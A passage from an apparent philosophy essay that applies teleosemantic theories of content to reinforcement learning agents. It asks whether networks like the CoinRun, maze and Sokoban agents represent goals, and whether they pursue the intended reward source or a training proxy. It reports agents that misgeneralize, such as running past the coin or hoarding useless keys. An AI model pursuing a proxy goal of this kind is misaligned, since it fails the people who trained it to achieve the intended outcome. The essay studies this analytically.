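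The channels also seem to meet Neander's requirement for a detector, since they respond to the cheese across many different mazes. They steer the agent towards whatever activates them, so under the detector rule the agent would have the goal of reaching cheese, or at least something that looks like cheese. An agent known for pursuing the wrong goal therefore appears to contain a state directed at the right one, alongside a tendency to head for the corner. Mini and colleagues did not find comparable channels for the corner. They could strengthen the tendency to go there by adding a pattern of activity, but subtracting the same pattern did not weaken it.

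### The actor and the critic

By design, the CoinRun network has a shared trunk that processes the image and feeds two output stages, or heads. The actor head gives the probabilities of the actions, and the critic head predicts how much reward is still to come. This division can make the critic look like the part that has desires and the actor like the part that acts on them.

Langosco and colleagues tested what the critic had learned by comparing its predictions on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. In a typical run, the critic's prediction peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin had always been in training. If the actor were trying to reach the point where the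 critic's prediction was highest, it should have stopped there or come back, but it kept going through the wall in all 114 cases.

The researchers conclude that the two heads learned different proxies: the critic assigns high value to being at the wall, and the actor moves right. This convincingly describes what each head does in the altered levels, but it doesn't show that any state in the actor has moving right as its content.

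The result is less strange than it sounds, because the actor never uses the critic's prediction. While the agent plays, both heads take input from the trunk, and neither takes input from the other. During training, the update procedure uses the critic's predictions to calculate the same kind of error as DQN does. Suppose a step to the right brings no reward but raises the prediction from 6 to 8. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the error is $0 + 0.999 \times 8 - 6$, or about 1.99, so the update makes that step more likely in similar situations. The update procedure is therefore the prediction's consumer during training, and engineers designed it to use the prediction. On Millikan's theory, the prediction then describes how much reward is coming, since the updates work as intended only if it is roughly right. Once training stops, the prediction has no consumer, and engineers could delete the critic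 without changing how the agent plays.

So the critic's prediction can't be the directive state that guides a finished agent, and the higher value it assigns to the wall doesn't give the agent the goal of reaching the wall. DQN's value estimates do guide it, because it picks the action with the highest estimated value. Neander's theory also has trouble explaining how the critic's prediction could be about future reward, since future reward can't cause a present state. On her theory, the critic could at most be a detector of walls and other sights that precede reward.

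The trunk and the actor remain as a possible producer and consumer, but the trunk has to serve both the actor and the critic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that these two heads may need different features, and that training one can interfere with the other. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by giving each head its own trunk, in the family of games that includes CoinRun. Compared with a shared trunk, the actor's trunk carried 20% less information about which training level the agent was in and 23% more about which action it had just taken. The critic's trunk carried 35% more information about the level and 48% less about the action. Both carried more information about the value of the agent's situation.

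They also give a simple example of what an actor needs. An agent on an assembly line must accept good parts and reject defective ones. The most compressed representation that still lets the actor choose perfectly has just two states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. It discards the shape of the part, the level and everything else. Each state leads to one fixed action, so on Ward's test they would be triggers, not representations of a goal. Real networks don't compress this far, but the example shows that good performance doesn't require a state that stands for what the agent is trying to achieve.

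### Networks that plan

The division between producer and consumer is clearest in systems like MuZero, a game-playing program with a learned model of its environment. A search procedure applies this model to possible sequences of moves and picks the action with the best predicted long-run consequences. The model produces predictions and the search consumes them. Training shaped only the model, since engineers wrote the search procedure, but Millikan allows functions to come from design as well as from learning. Neander's definition fits less well because the predicted positions lie in the future.

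A network can also learn to plan without an explicit model. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that performs several rounds of internal calculation before each move. They trained probes to predict, from the network's internal activity, whether the agent would later step onto each square and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

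To find out whether the network used these routes, they built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activity so that the squares on the short route read "never" and the first square of the long route read as a step in that direction. The agent solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which of the three layers they changed. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. Redirecting a box worked less often, from 56% of cases in the first layer to 81% in the third.

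In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analyzed another network of the same design and found they could read its plans directly from individual channels. A high value at a square in one of these "path channels" means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. When they erased what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The path channels feed a small set of channels that encode the next move, and these feed the output stage. Changing the next-move channels could make the agent take a different move in 99.7% of cases.

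Their work also shows why a probe is not enough. Using an earlier probe for the agent's movements to change its route worked in only 20.7% of cases, while changing the corresponding path channels worked in 53.2%. The researchers attribute the difference to the probes picking up channels that merely correlate with the plan.

The path channels are the best candidates for directive representations in any of these agents. They can encode many alternative routes, the later stages act on whichever route the channels hold, and training shaped both the encoding and its use. The plan both describes what the agent will do and causes the agent to do it, which is how Millikan describes a human intention. Neander's theory is less useful here because the planned pushes haven't happened yet. It applies more easily to a few other channels in the same network, which mostly encode where the targets are.

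A plan is not quite the same as the aim behind it. The network builds routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, so every completed plan ends with a box on a target. But nobody has found a separate state that represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets and could have represented a different aim. That aim seems to be built into how the network makes plans, as does the preference for short routes. In training, the agent lost 0.1 points for each step, but the path channels do not record how long a route is. The network usually picks the shorter route because its two ends meet sooner, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

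### Consumers that can act independently

Butlin thinks representation takes more than a producer and a consumer. In a flintlock pistol, pulling the trigger makes a flint strike steel, and the spark ignites the powder. The spark has a producer and a consumer, but it would be odd to say it tells the powder that someone has pulled the trigger. He makes the same point about vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when the blood is too concentrated and that makes the kidneys retain water. We can explain this process by its causes and functions, and calling the hormone a message adds nothing to the explanation.

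When an ant rushes towards the source of a chemical alarm signal, it uses machinery for turning and running that also serves many other purposes. One explanation covers how the ant runs, and another covers how the signal gets it to run at the right time and to the right place. Butlin argues that talk of representation is useful in the second explanation. He proposes that a state with a producer and a consumer is a representation if the smallest mechanism that is sensitive to the state is separate from the smallest mechanism that generates the behaviour. The two mechanisms may share parts, but neither may be a part of the other. He leaves open whether some states qualify in another way.

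The final layer of a policy network does not meet the condition. It gives each action $a$ a score

$$z_a = w_a \cdot h + b_a$$

where $h$ is now the activity in the layer before, $w_a$ is a list of weights and $b_a$ is a fixed number called a bias. It then turns the scores into probabilities. If the behaviour is the network's output, the mechanism that is sensitive to $h$ and the mechanism that generates the output are the same layer. It responds to $h$ much as the powder responds to the spark.

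We might instead count the character's movement in the game as the behaviour. The game's code generates that movement, and would do so even if a person pressed the keys. The code is therefore a separate mechanism from the network, and the network's commands could count as representations that the game consumes. Training adapts the network to the game without changing the game, but programmers did write the game to respond to commands, so Millikan could perhaps accept that the two cooperate. The resulting contents would still be very modest, because the rule pairs one command with a jump and another with a step to the right. An agent whose only directive states were like these would have the goal of making each move as it made it, but not the goal of reaching a coin. The same would apply to a robot's commands to its motors.

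The Sokoban network comes closer to meeting Butlin's condition. The stage that extracts the next move from the plan seems to be distinct from the stage that turns that move into output, and researchers can control the output directly without changing the plan. The maze agent can navigate with no cheese present, so the layers that generate its moves do not depend on the cheese channels. But Mini and colleagues did not separate the layers that read those channels from the layers that generate the moves, so it isn't clear whether the maze network meets the condition.

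### Doing without the division

Even in the Sokoban network, the producer and the consumer overlap. The path channels extend one another's routes and suppress conflicting ones, so the channels that hold a plan also help make and use it. Philosophers have raised a similar doubt about brains, where the same regions often both produce and consume representations.

Shea's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't require dividing the system into producers and consumers. It holds that content comes from correlations that help to explain what the whole system does, so how a state arises, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour results can all be relevant. The cheese channels would have content because their correlation with the cheese's location helps to explain how the agent got to the cheese in training, even if we couldn't say exactly where the producer ends. Landau and Keren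 read Shea as emphasising the downstream consumers of a representation. Their reading is compatible with this one if their point is that something must use a state, since a correlation that nothing uses explains none of the system's success.

This seems the better way to assign descriptive content to a network trained all at once, but it doesn't by itself show that the network has goals. A state could help explain the CoinRun agent's success by registering monsters, without representing anything the agent is trying to bring about.

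### Explicit and implicit goals

Some networks have an explicit goal because engineers give them one. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the policy takes a representation of the goal as a second input and computes $\pi(a \mid o, g)$ instead of $\pi(a \mid o)$. Changing $g$ from one place to another sends the agent somewhere else without changing the weights. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses this separation to vary the goal representation while keeping the learning algorithm the same. Its experiments give navigation agents an exact representation of how many steps away the goal is, then add increasing amounts of noise to it.

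This arrangement easily satisfies Millikan's rule for goals. Whoever or whatever sets $g$ is the producer, the policy is the consumer, and a mapping rule pairs each value of $g$ with a destination. The detector rule doesn't apply, because $g$ need not respond to anything in the agent's surroundings. For example, an operator can give the agent a goal by typing in a destination.

An agent with an implicit goal tends towards some outcome, but has no internal state that represents that outcome. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right might be like this. No experiment described above found a state in its network that researchers could edit to send it somewhere else. Training may simply have given the action of moving right a large bias $b_a$ in the final layer. The agent would then go right unless a monster or a pit in the image raised another action's score enough. It would also go through a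 permeable wall, and jump against a solid one until the level ended. Nobody has shown that the agent works this way, and the real mechanism is probably more complicated, but the agent's behaviour gives little reason to think that it represents a destination.

On Ward's test, the bias is only a trigger, even though it is a state with alternatives. Training could have raised the bias for moving left instead, so one could argue that perhaps the set of biases represents a direction to go in, with the training procedure as its producer. But a bias makes one action more likely wherever the agent is, so it can't bring about the same outcome by different means. In Shea's machine, by contrast, the adjustable register specifies a place, and the machine goes there from either side, moving left or right as needed. Papineau's more permissive version might still count the bias as a desire, if training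 retained it because of where it took the agent. But that would attribute a desire to a fixed number that the network adds to a score, which seems a good reason to prefer the stricter rule here.

If the CoinRun agent does work like this, Millikan's rule doesn't give it the goal of reaching the coin or the end of the level, because none of its states has either as its directive content. The detector rule doesn't give it either goal, because nothing in the level triggers a fixed bias. The network as a whole would still have whatever function training gave it, and it could fail to perform that function by running past the coin. But that isn't enough for it to have a goal, since a stomach can also fail to perform its function and has no goals.

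## Intended goal or proxy when both always occurred together in training

The CoinRun network may have no state that represents a destination, in which case neither the coin nor the end of the level is its goal. But other trained networks do have such states, and someone may find one here. Suppose a state of the network steers the character to the right-hand end of the level, later layers use that state, and training shaped both the state and those layers. Does the state represent the coin or the end of the level?

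In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so getting the coin and reaching the end both fit everything the agent did there. Shah and colleagues define an agent's goals as those consistent with its behaviour. On that definition, the agent had both goals in training but only the goal of reaching the end in the test levels. Teleosemantics rules out this answer because it makes content depend on history, and moving the coin after training doesn't change the agent's history.

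### The case for the coin

According to the consumer-based argument, the steering state directs the agent to touch the coin, because touching the coin explains why training retained the state. Only the coin ever brought reward, so when a run succeeded, the updates strengthened the state's influence on the agent's moves because the character had touched the coin. Running right led to reward because the coin lay in that direction, so the state also describes the coin as being at the far right.

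On this view, the agent in the test levels has the intended goal but is wrong about where the coin is. Similarly, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet still has the goal of eating. The usual description, that the agent learned the wrong goal, would be mistaken.

The argument assumes that the content of the agent's goal is the event that triggered the reward, not the earlier steps that led to it. Moving right led to the end of the level, which led to the coin. Papineau's criterion, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, picks the immediate effect that a desire produces at the lowest level of analysis at which the desire still appears as a single component. That seems to favour moving right or reaching the end, but so strict a reading would also imply that a frog aims only to stick out its tongue. Someone who thinks the goal is the coin can reply that the criterion is meant to exclude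 effects that depend on other parts of the same system, as the circulation of oxygen depends on the lungs. Once the agent is at the end of a training level, no other part of it has to do anything for it to touch the coin. The criterion doesn't clearly settle which of these is the goal.

Agents sometimes pursue an earlier step for its own sake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests with them, and rewarded it only for opening chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

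The argument also assumes that the correct mapping rule pairs the steering state with positions of the coin. Bee dances varied with the location of nectar, which is why the nectar rule explains the bees' success better than its rivals do. But the coin was at the end of every training level, so a rule that pairs the state with the end of the level fits the agent's successes equally well. The case for the coin therefore has to rest on what caused the reward.

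### The case for the end of the level

The informational argument starts from Neander's causal sensitivity requirement. Making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's average reward. If the coin also had no effect on the steering state during training, training can't have favoured that state as a response to coins, only as a response to whatever did cause it, such as the scenery near the end of the level. According to the detector rule, the agent's goal is then to reach the end. It therefore makes no mistake in the test levels, because it achieves that goal.

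This argument assumes that the network is insensitive to the coin, and the evidence for that is good but incomplete. The tests used finished agents, but the requirement covers all of training, and a network could respond to coins early on and stop later. The finished agent also missed the coin less often than it would have if it treated the coin as invisible. When Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image most affected the critic's prediction, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin, which suggests the coin had some effect. If even slight sensitivity is enough, the argument doesn't rule out the coin.

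The informational argument also assumes that the steering state responds to something in the level. When the end wall was permeable, the agent ran straight through it, so the wall was apparently not its destination. If the agent goes right whatever it sees, it has no goal under the detector rule. The argument therefore gives a stronger reason to think that the goal is not the coin than to think that it is the end of the level.

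### A two-input illustration

Training can produce an agent that ignores the only thing that ever earned it a reward. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* suggests that this happens because agents tend to learn the simplest goal that works in training, since more settings of the weights produce it. A commenter suggests asking instead which response grows fastest when the weights start out small. The example below illustrates the commenter's suggestion but does not model the real CoinRun network.

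The agent can move left or right, and it has two inputs. The coin cue $x_c$ is 0.1 if the coin is to the right and −0.1 if it is to the left. The position cue $x_p$ is 1 whenever the end of the level is to the right. The probability of moving right is

$$\pi = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad s = w_c\,x_c + w_p\,x_p$$

Both weights start at zero, so at first the agent moves right half the time. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, and moving right earns a reward of 1. After each rewarded move, the policy-gradient rule changes the weights by

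$$\Delta w_c = \alpha\,(1-\pi)\,x_c, \qquad \Delta w_p = \alpha\,(1-\pi)\,x_p$$

Each change is proportional to the size of the input, so the weight on position grows ten times as fast as the weight on the coin. A cue's contribution to the score $s$ is its weight multiplied by its size. The factor of ten therefore enters twice, and the contributions of the coin and position cues are in the ratio 1 to 100. Suppose training continues until $w_p$ is 5 and $w_c$ is 0.5:

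| Situation | Coin's contribution | Position's contribution | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level | +0.05 | +5 | 99.4% |
| Coin moved to the left | −0.05 | +5 | 99.3% |
| Coin to the right, position cue removed | +0.05 | 0 | 51.2% |

So the agent goes right even when the coin is on the left. Further training on the same levels would hardly help, because the factor $(1-\pi)$ is now below 1% and both weights have almost stopped changing.

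Something similar happens in real networks. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze and then retrained them to find another. If the two objects had the same colour or shape, the agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. The feature they already valued was enough to get the reward, so they had little reason to learn about the new one.

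In the illustration, every update depended on the coin, so the consumer-based argument applies as before. The informational argument is harder to apply because the agent is slightly sensitive to the coin. Moving the coin changes the probability of going right by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Training favoured this sensitivity because it made rewarded moves a little more likely, yet it would be odd to conclude that the agent's steering state represents the coin. An informational theorist could say that the sensitivities that contributed most to success determine content, so the state represents position. This is reasonable, but it adds a question of degree that is absent from Neander's requirement.

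### Twin agents

Engineers could train two copies of the same untrained network on the same levels with the same random numbers, rewarding one for touching the coin and the other for reaching the end. Because the two events happen at the same moment in every training level, the networks would receive the same updates and finish with the same weights. Both would run past the coin if the engineers later moved it.

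The consumer-based argument implies that the twins have different goals, because different events caused their rewards. In a test level, one twin is looking for the coin in the wrong place, while the other is doing what it aims to do. The informational argument implies that they have the same goal, because the same things trigger their states and training favoured the same responses.

It isn't absurd in itself for physically identical agents to differ in content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists tend to accept that exact replicas can represent different things, for instance because they learned in different surroundings. But the twins saw the same images, made the same moves and received the same reward values. Their histories differ only in which event the reward code checked for. A theory based on causal explanation can appeal to this causal difference,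 but the difference doesn't affect what either twin would do in any level.

The difference can be even smaller. Suppose a program stores one number as both the position of the coin and the end of the level, and gives the reward when the agent gets there. Then nothing in training makes the coin, rather than the end of the level, responsible for the reward. Only the programmer's intentions could distinguish them, and those are a poor guide to the agent's goal. Whether the coin is the goal under the consumer-based account would thus depend on how the programmer wrote a few lines of code.

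Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to find an object in a maze and then made them choose between its colour and its shape. Agents trained with the same reward and procedure could have different preferences if they had different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. If an agent's goal is whatever brought its reward, all these agents have the same goal. The detector rule can give them different goals that match what they head for, which is an advantage if goals are supposed to explain why agents behave differently.

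### Properties that always occur together

Fodor used the example of a frog to raise the general problem. Suppose that in the frog's environment every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Then snapping at flies was as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and we seem unable to tell from the history of selection which of them the frog's state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this supposition unrealistic, since frogs also encounter specks that are not flies. In CoinRun, however, the coin and the end of the level did always occur together in training, because a program put the coin there in every training level.

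Millikan and Neander can each answer Fodor, but their answers differ, both for the frog and for CoinRun. Other philosophers have looked for a way to avoid choosing between the two answers.

Nicholas Agar includes all the relevant properties in the content, so the frog's state means "small, dark, moving frog food". On this view, the CoinRun agent's goal would be the coin at the end of the level. Most test levels have no coin at the end, so the agent would fail in them whatever it did, even if it went straight to the coin. Artiga objects that combining properties this way avoids indeterminacy only by producing contents that neither scientists nor common sense would accept.

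For Martinez, what a state represents depends on what makes the properties occur together. A fly's smallness, darkness and food value occur together because of the kind of thing a fly is, so the frog's state represents that kind. In training, the program that builds CoinRun's levels keeps the coin, the wall and the far right together, so the content would be something like "the finish". This describes the training levels naturally, but in the test levels the three no longer all occur together, and the proposal doesn't determine which of them the agent is still pursuing.

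Artiga combines this idea with Millikan's theory. We first list the properties needed in the Normal explanation of the consumer's success, and then choose the one that best explains why the others occur with it. For example, dragonflies have neurons that fire in response to small moving targets and make the insect chase them. If dragonflies ate only mosquitoes, the neurons would represent mosquitoes, because being a mosquito explains why the target is small, winged and nourishing, while being small doesn't explain the other properties.

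In CoinRun, this rule favours the proxy if the program lays out a level and then puts the coin at the end, because the position of the end then explains the position of the coin, and not the other way round. The content is then the end of the level, so a consumer-based theory doesn't automatically favour the coin. If the program fixes both positions together, neither explains the other, and the result is Agar's combined content. Artiga may not want to extend the rule this far, since his examples concern several properties of one thing, whereas the coin and the end of the level are two things in one place.

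Bergman (2024) proposes in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that a state can have several contents at once. The frog's state means both that a speck is flitting by and that an insect is. If the speck is a pellet, the state is correct about the speck and incorrect about the insect. The CoinRun agent's state would similarly be right about the end of the level and wrong about the coin.

Bergman also discusses a case of Martinez's that is much like the test levels. A frog sees a speck moving too fast for any frog to catch. Several mapping rules give the same results for all the specks that earlier frogs caught but different results for this one, and past success can't show which rule is correct. Bergman compares this to the philosopher Saul Kripke's imaginary operation "quus", which gives the same results as addition for numbers below 57 but different results after that. Similarly, a rule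 about coins and a rule about ends of levels give the same results on every training level and differ only in the tests.

This seems right about descriptive content when history left the question open, but it is less satisfactory for goals. A description can be partly correct, but an agent has to pursue one goal or the other when they conflict. In CoinRun, touching the coin ends the level, so an agent that takes a coin halfway along can't also reach the end. If we say the agent has both goals, we still don't know what it will do when it can't achieve both, which is what we most want to know.

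### What ascribing content is for

The closest biological parallel is Pietroski's story of the kimu, whose morning climb to look at red things happens to keep them away from predators, the snorf. Unlike the frog's speck and food, which are the same object, the red things and the absence of predators are separate, and only the local geography keeps them together. The wall and the coin are also separate. Red corresponds to the end of the level and safety to the coin, so planting a red flag among the snorf is like moving the coin. The cases differ in that the kimu may never have seen a snorf, whereas the coin was on the screen at the end of every successful run, so the CoinRun network could have learned to respond to it.

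On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents fewer snorf. Millikan argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it, since a tortoise can represent food in a certain direction although food value is not visible. Price defends the verdict about the kimu by arguing that contents should make sense of behaviour, and that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. One could similarly argue that getting a coin is a better reason to cross a level full of monsters than standing next to a wall.

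The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two replies to Price. The kimu's desire to see red may be reason enough for their behaviour, and the purpose of content in such a case may not be to make sense of behaviour. The first reply is especially strong for a network. Safety is good for the kimu whatever they represent, but a coin is better than a wall for the CoinRun agent only because someone attached a reward to it. Price's argument would work for the agent only if reward were already in some sense good for it.

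Neander and the philosopher Peter Schulte develop the second reply using standard theories of vision, which hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before any deeper properties that matter for survival. Millikan's theory conflicts with this, because it implies that the kimu represent safety from predators without first representing red. The same objection applies to the claim that a network's steering state represents the coin, if no earlier stage picks up the coin's colour or outline.

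Perhaps each side is right about a different use of content. To predict where an agent will go in a new level, we need to know what it responds to. We also need a standard other than its behaviour to judge whether it has succeeded, and the history of reward supplies one. Bergman distinguishes several purposes that we expect content to serve, including setting a standard of correctness and making sense of behaviour, and the same content need not be best for all of them.

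This division is too simple, because we can also predict the agent's behaviour by saying that it wants the coin and believes the coin is at the far right. But an agent that wanted coins would normally change that belief on seeing one nearby. To fit the evidence, we have to suppose that seeing a coin cannot correct the CoinRun agent's belief, and then wanting the coin amounts in practice to wanting to reach the end. The designers don't need the coin content to judge the agent a failure either, since they can use their own standard. The coin ascription is therefore less useful for this agent. A follower of Millikan can reply that content depends on history whether or not it is useful to us, but this reply gives up Price's argument for the coin.

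Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any test can objectively settle what an agent's goal is. One of their reasons is that we can always describe a goal in more detail. The same play may fit both the goal of winning a tennis match and that of winning it by a certain margin. They are right that no finite set of tests leaves exactly one candidate, but tests can still eliminate candidates, as the permeable wall did.

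### Separating the goals in training

The most direct way to weaken the proxy is to train on some levels where it fails. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random. Randomising its position in 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in the tests, and randomising it more often helped further. The two-input illustration suggests why. If the coin is on the left and the agent moves left, the reward increases the weight on the coin and reduces the weight on position. But an agent that goes right 99.3% of the time will rarely make that move.

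If an agent reliably goes to the coin wherever it is, its goal is the coin on both accounts, because the coin brought the reward and the agent responds to the coin.

A small amount of variation isn't always enough. When Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese in their maze within a region around the top right-hand corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. In a 2025 follow-up, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three similar maze games and varied the share of training levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy. They count a level as separating the two if some best way of pursuing the proxy is not a best way of pursuing the intended goal. With ordinary training, agents kept pursuing the corner until about 10% of the levels had the cheese somewhere else. In another game, where the proxy was a dish that usually had the cheese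 on it, separating the two in about 1% of levels was enough.

They also prove that if separating levels are rare enough, an agent that always pursues the proxy can come as close to the best possible reward as training requires. To fix this, they recommend returning repeatedly to the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the reward it could have earned. With that method, 1% was enough in the corner game too.

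An agent trained in the ordinary way with the cheese out of the corner in 1% of levels still heads for the corner. This example doesn't raise Fodor's problem in its pure form, because the cheese and the corner didn't always occur together in training. The cheese was present at every success, including those away from the corner. Since a Normal explanation should cite conditions that held in as many successes as possible, the consumer-based case for cheese is stronger here than the case for the coin in CoinRun. Better evidence about what brought the reward can thus strengthen the consumer-based verdict without making it a better predictor of what the agent does.

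Colour can also be a proxy. In a second maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek studied a simplified version over more than 10 million episodes and concluded that the agents had learned to detect the object through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The original result may therefore not show that such networks generally favour colour over shape.

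Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. They trained 298 agents on objects that combined a colour with a shape, such as a red cross, and then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, since scores based on some of the choices predicted which object an agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. The cross was the most influential feature and the colour black the least. A simple model with 57 parameters shared by all the agents predicted their preferences well from their training alone. In the model, as in the two-input illustration, some features gain value faster than others each time the agent is rewarded. Brown and Young trained each agent with only one random seed, so the study can't show how much luck affected any single agent.

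We can learn a good deal from these results about what the agents are sensitive to. If an agent trained on red crosses prefers a blue cross to a red ring, its choice depends more on shape than on colour. But it may be aiming at crosses and have found one, as the detector rule implies, or it may be aiming at red crosses, the only things that ever brought it reward, and have mistaken the blue cross for one.

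Knowing exactly how a policy works doesn't remove the choice between the intended goal and a proxy. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent that had to cross a small grid containing lava to reach a goal square. Its policy was a decision tree, a short list of yes-or-no checks that a person can read. The agent solved the training level, but its checks amounted to following the wall and avoiding lava, and it got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. Retraining on randomised levels fixed the problem. Anyone reading the original tree could see that it took no account of the goal square, and could work out what the agent would do in any level. A tree this simple may well have no goal. If it has one, an informational theorist will deny that it is the square, because no check responds to the square. A consumer-based theorist can still say that it is, because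 training kept those checks only because they led the agent there.

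## Object in the world, sensor reading or reward signal

Suppose engineers retrain the CoinRun agent with the coin in a random place in every level, until it goes to the coin wherever the coin is. The end of the level is no longer a serious candidate for the agent's goal, but the pixels and the reward signal still are. The agent could find the coin only through the pixels, and touching the coin could change the weights only through the reward. The coin is in the middle of a causal chain, so anyone who says it is the goal needs a reason for choosing it over the pixels and the reward signal.

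### The chain from object to weight change

A frog's snap belongs to a similar chain:

| Step | CoinRun agent | Frog |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A coin, which is an entry in the game's memory | A fly |
| Sensor reading | The pixels that the game draws | Light on the retina |
| Inner state | Activity that marks the coin's place | Firing in the visual system |
| Action | Moves and jumps | A snap of the tongue |
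| Contact | The character touches the coin | The frog swallows the fly |
| Payoff | A reward of 10 | Nourishment, and later more offspring |
| Lasting effect | The update changes the weights | Genes for snapping become more common |

The coin is only an entry in a program's memory, but it still differs from the pixels. A programmer could paint a coin onto the image at a spot where the game has none. The agent would presumably run there, and nothing would happen when it arrived. It would have failed if its goal is the coin, but succeeded if its goal is to reach a coin-shaped patch of pixels.

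The difficulty has the same form at both ends of the chain. Let $R$ be the inner state. Once we know which image the network received, knowing whether there was really a coin tells us nothing more about $R$:

$$P(R \mid \text{image}, \text{coin}) = P(R \mid \text{image})$$

Likewise, once we know the images, the actions and the rewards, we learn nothing more about how the weights changed by finding out whether a coin produced the rewards. So content would be the pixels if it were whatever is most closely tied to the inner state, and the reward if it were whatever is most closely tied to the weight change.

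### Bacteria that steer by magnets

Philosophers call the difficulty on the input side the problem of distal content. Dretske's example, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is a kind of ocean bacterium that needs to avoid oxygen. Its tiny internal magnets line up with magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment with little oxygen. Someone holding a bar magnet nearby can lead it upwards to its death.

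Whether this is misrepresentation depends on what the magnets have the function of indicating. The bar magnet has caused an error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favoured both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field. A second detector would not help much to settle which it is. If the bacteria could also find the sediment by sensing dim light, their inner state might still indicate "magnetic north or dim light".

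The problem of distal content differs from most of the debate about the frog. Garson points out in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that people who disagree about whether a toad represents food or a worm-like shape usually agree that it represents the thing in front of it, and disagree only about which property it represents that thing as having. The problem of distal content is whether the toad's state is about that thing or about something nearer, such as an image on the retina.

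Measuring correlations makes matters worse. When the coin affects $R$ only through the pixels, a standard result in information theory gives

$$I(\text{coin}; R) \le I(\text{pixels}; R)$$

where $I$ measures how much knowing one thing tells us about the other. A decoration that happened to look like a coin would spoil the match between $R$ and coins, but not the match between $R$ and pixels. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories do in fact assign contents at the wrong distance.

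### Learning new routes to the same object

Dretske proposed that an animal can represent something distal if it can keep learning new ways to detect it. Garson's example is a kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound, and can also learn to recognise them by smell. Any list of the sights and sounds that trigger its snake state may become out of date. The snake is what the old and new triggers have in common, so Dretske concludes that the state is about the snake.

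Barry Loewer and others have questioned this solution. One worry is that at any given moment the rat has learned only a limited number of signs, so its state could be about that list now and about a longer list next year. Garson replies that nothing in the rat has the function of responding to a particular list. Its learning mechanism has the function of making the state respond to whatever signs the mechanism recruits, and the list is the result so far. Schulte rejects this defence, partly because of how response functions change as an animal learns. If each new sign gives the rat's state a new function, then at every moment there is a definite list of signs that the state has the function of responding to.

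A network with frozen weights can't learn any new routes, so Dretske's proposal could apply only to its training. That raises another old objection, this one to an earlier version of his theory, in which a learning period fixes a concept's content and any new kind of trigger after that counts as an error. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresantation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, objects that there is no clear point at which people stop learning a concept. A pupil who mistakes an aeroplane for a bird after the learning period could have made the same mistake the day before it ended, so the pupil may have learned the concept "bird or aeroplane" instead.

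The first objection has little force against networks, because engineers end training at a definite step. The second has some force, since a painted coin could have appeared in the last training level. But running to it would have earned no reward, and more such levels would have weakened the agent's response to painted coins that it could tell from real ones. Reward plays the same role here as the teacher's corrections do for Gökel's pupil.

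A more serious problem is that training is too flexible. The rat's learning mechanism teaches it new signs of snakes, but policy-gradient training teaches the agent signs of anything that brings reward. If engineers started rewarding the agent for touching boxes, the same part of the network might come to respond to boxes. The reward, not the coin, stays constant through all this learning. Dretske's proposal therefore favors a content beyond the pixels, but it does not clearly favor the coin over the reward.

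### Fixed screens and varied views

Under Neander's second clause, the state represents coins if training favoured responding to pixels as a means of responding to coins, and not the reverse. Two imaginary networks can help test this clause. The first sees a single fixed screen on which a coin sometimes appears, always as the same pixels in the same place. The second moves through a three-dimensional world and sees coins from different distances and in different light.

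The clause implies that the state represents the coin in both networks. Even with the fixed screen, responding to the pixels helped only because a coin caused them. A strength of the clause is that its answer does not depend on how varied the training was.
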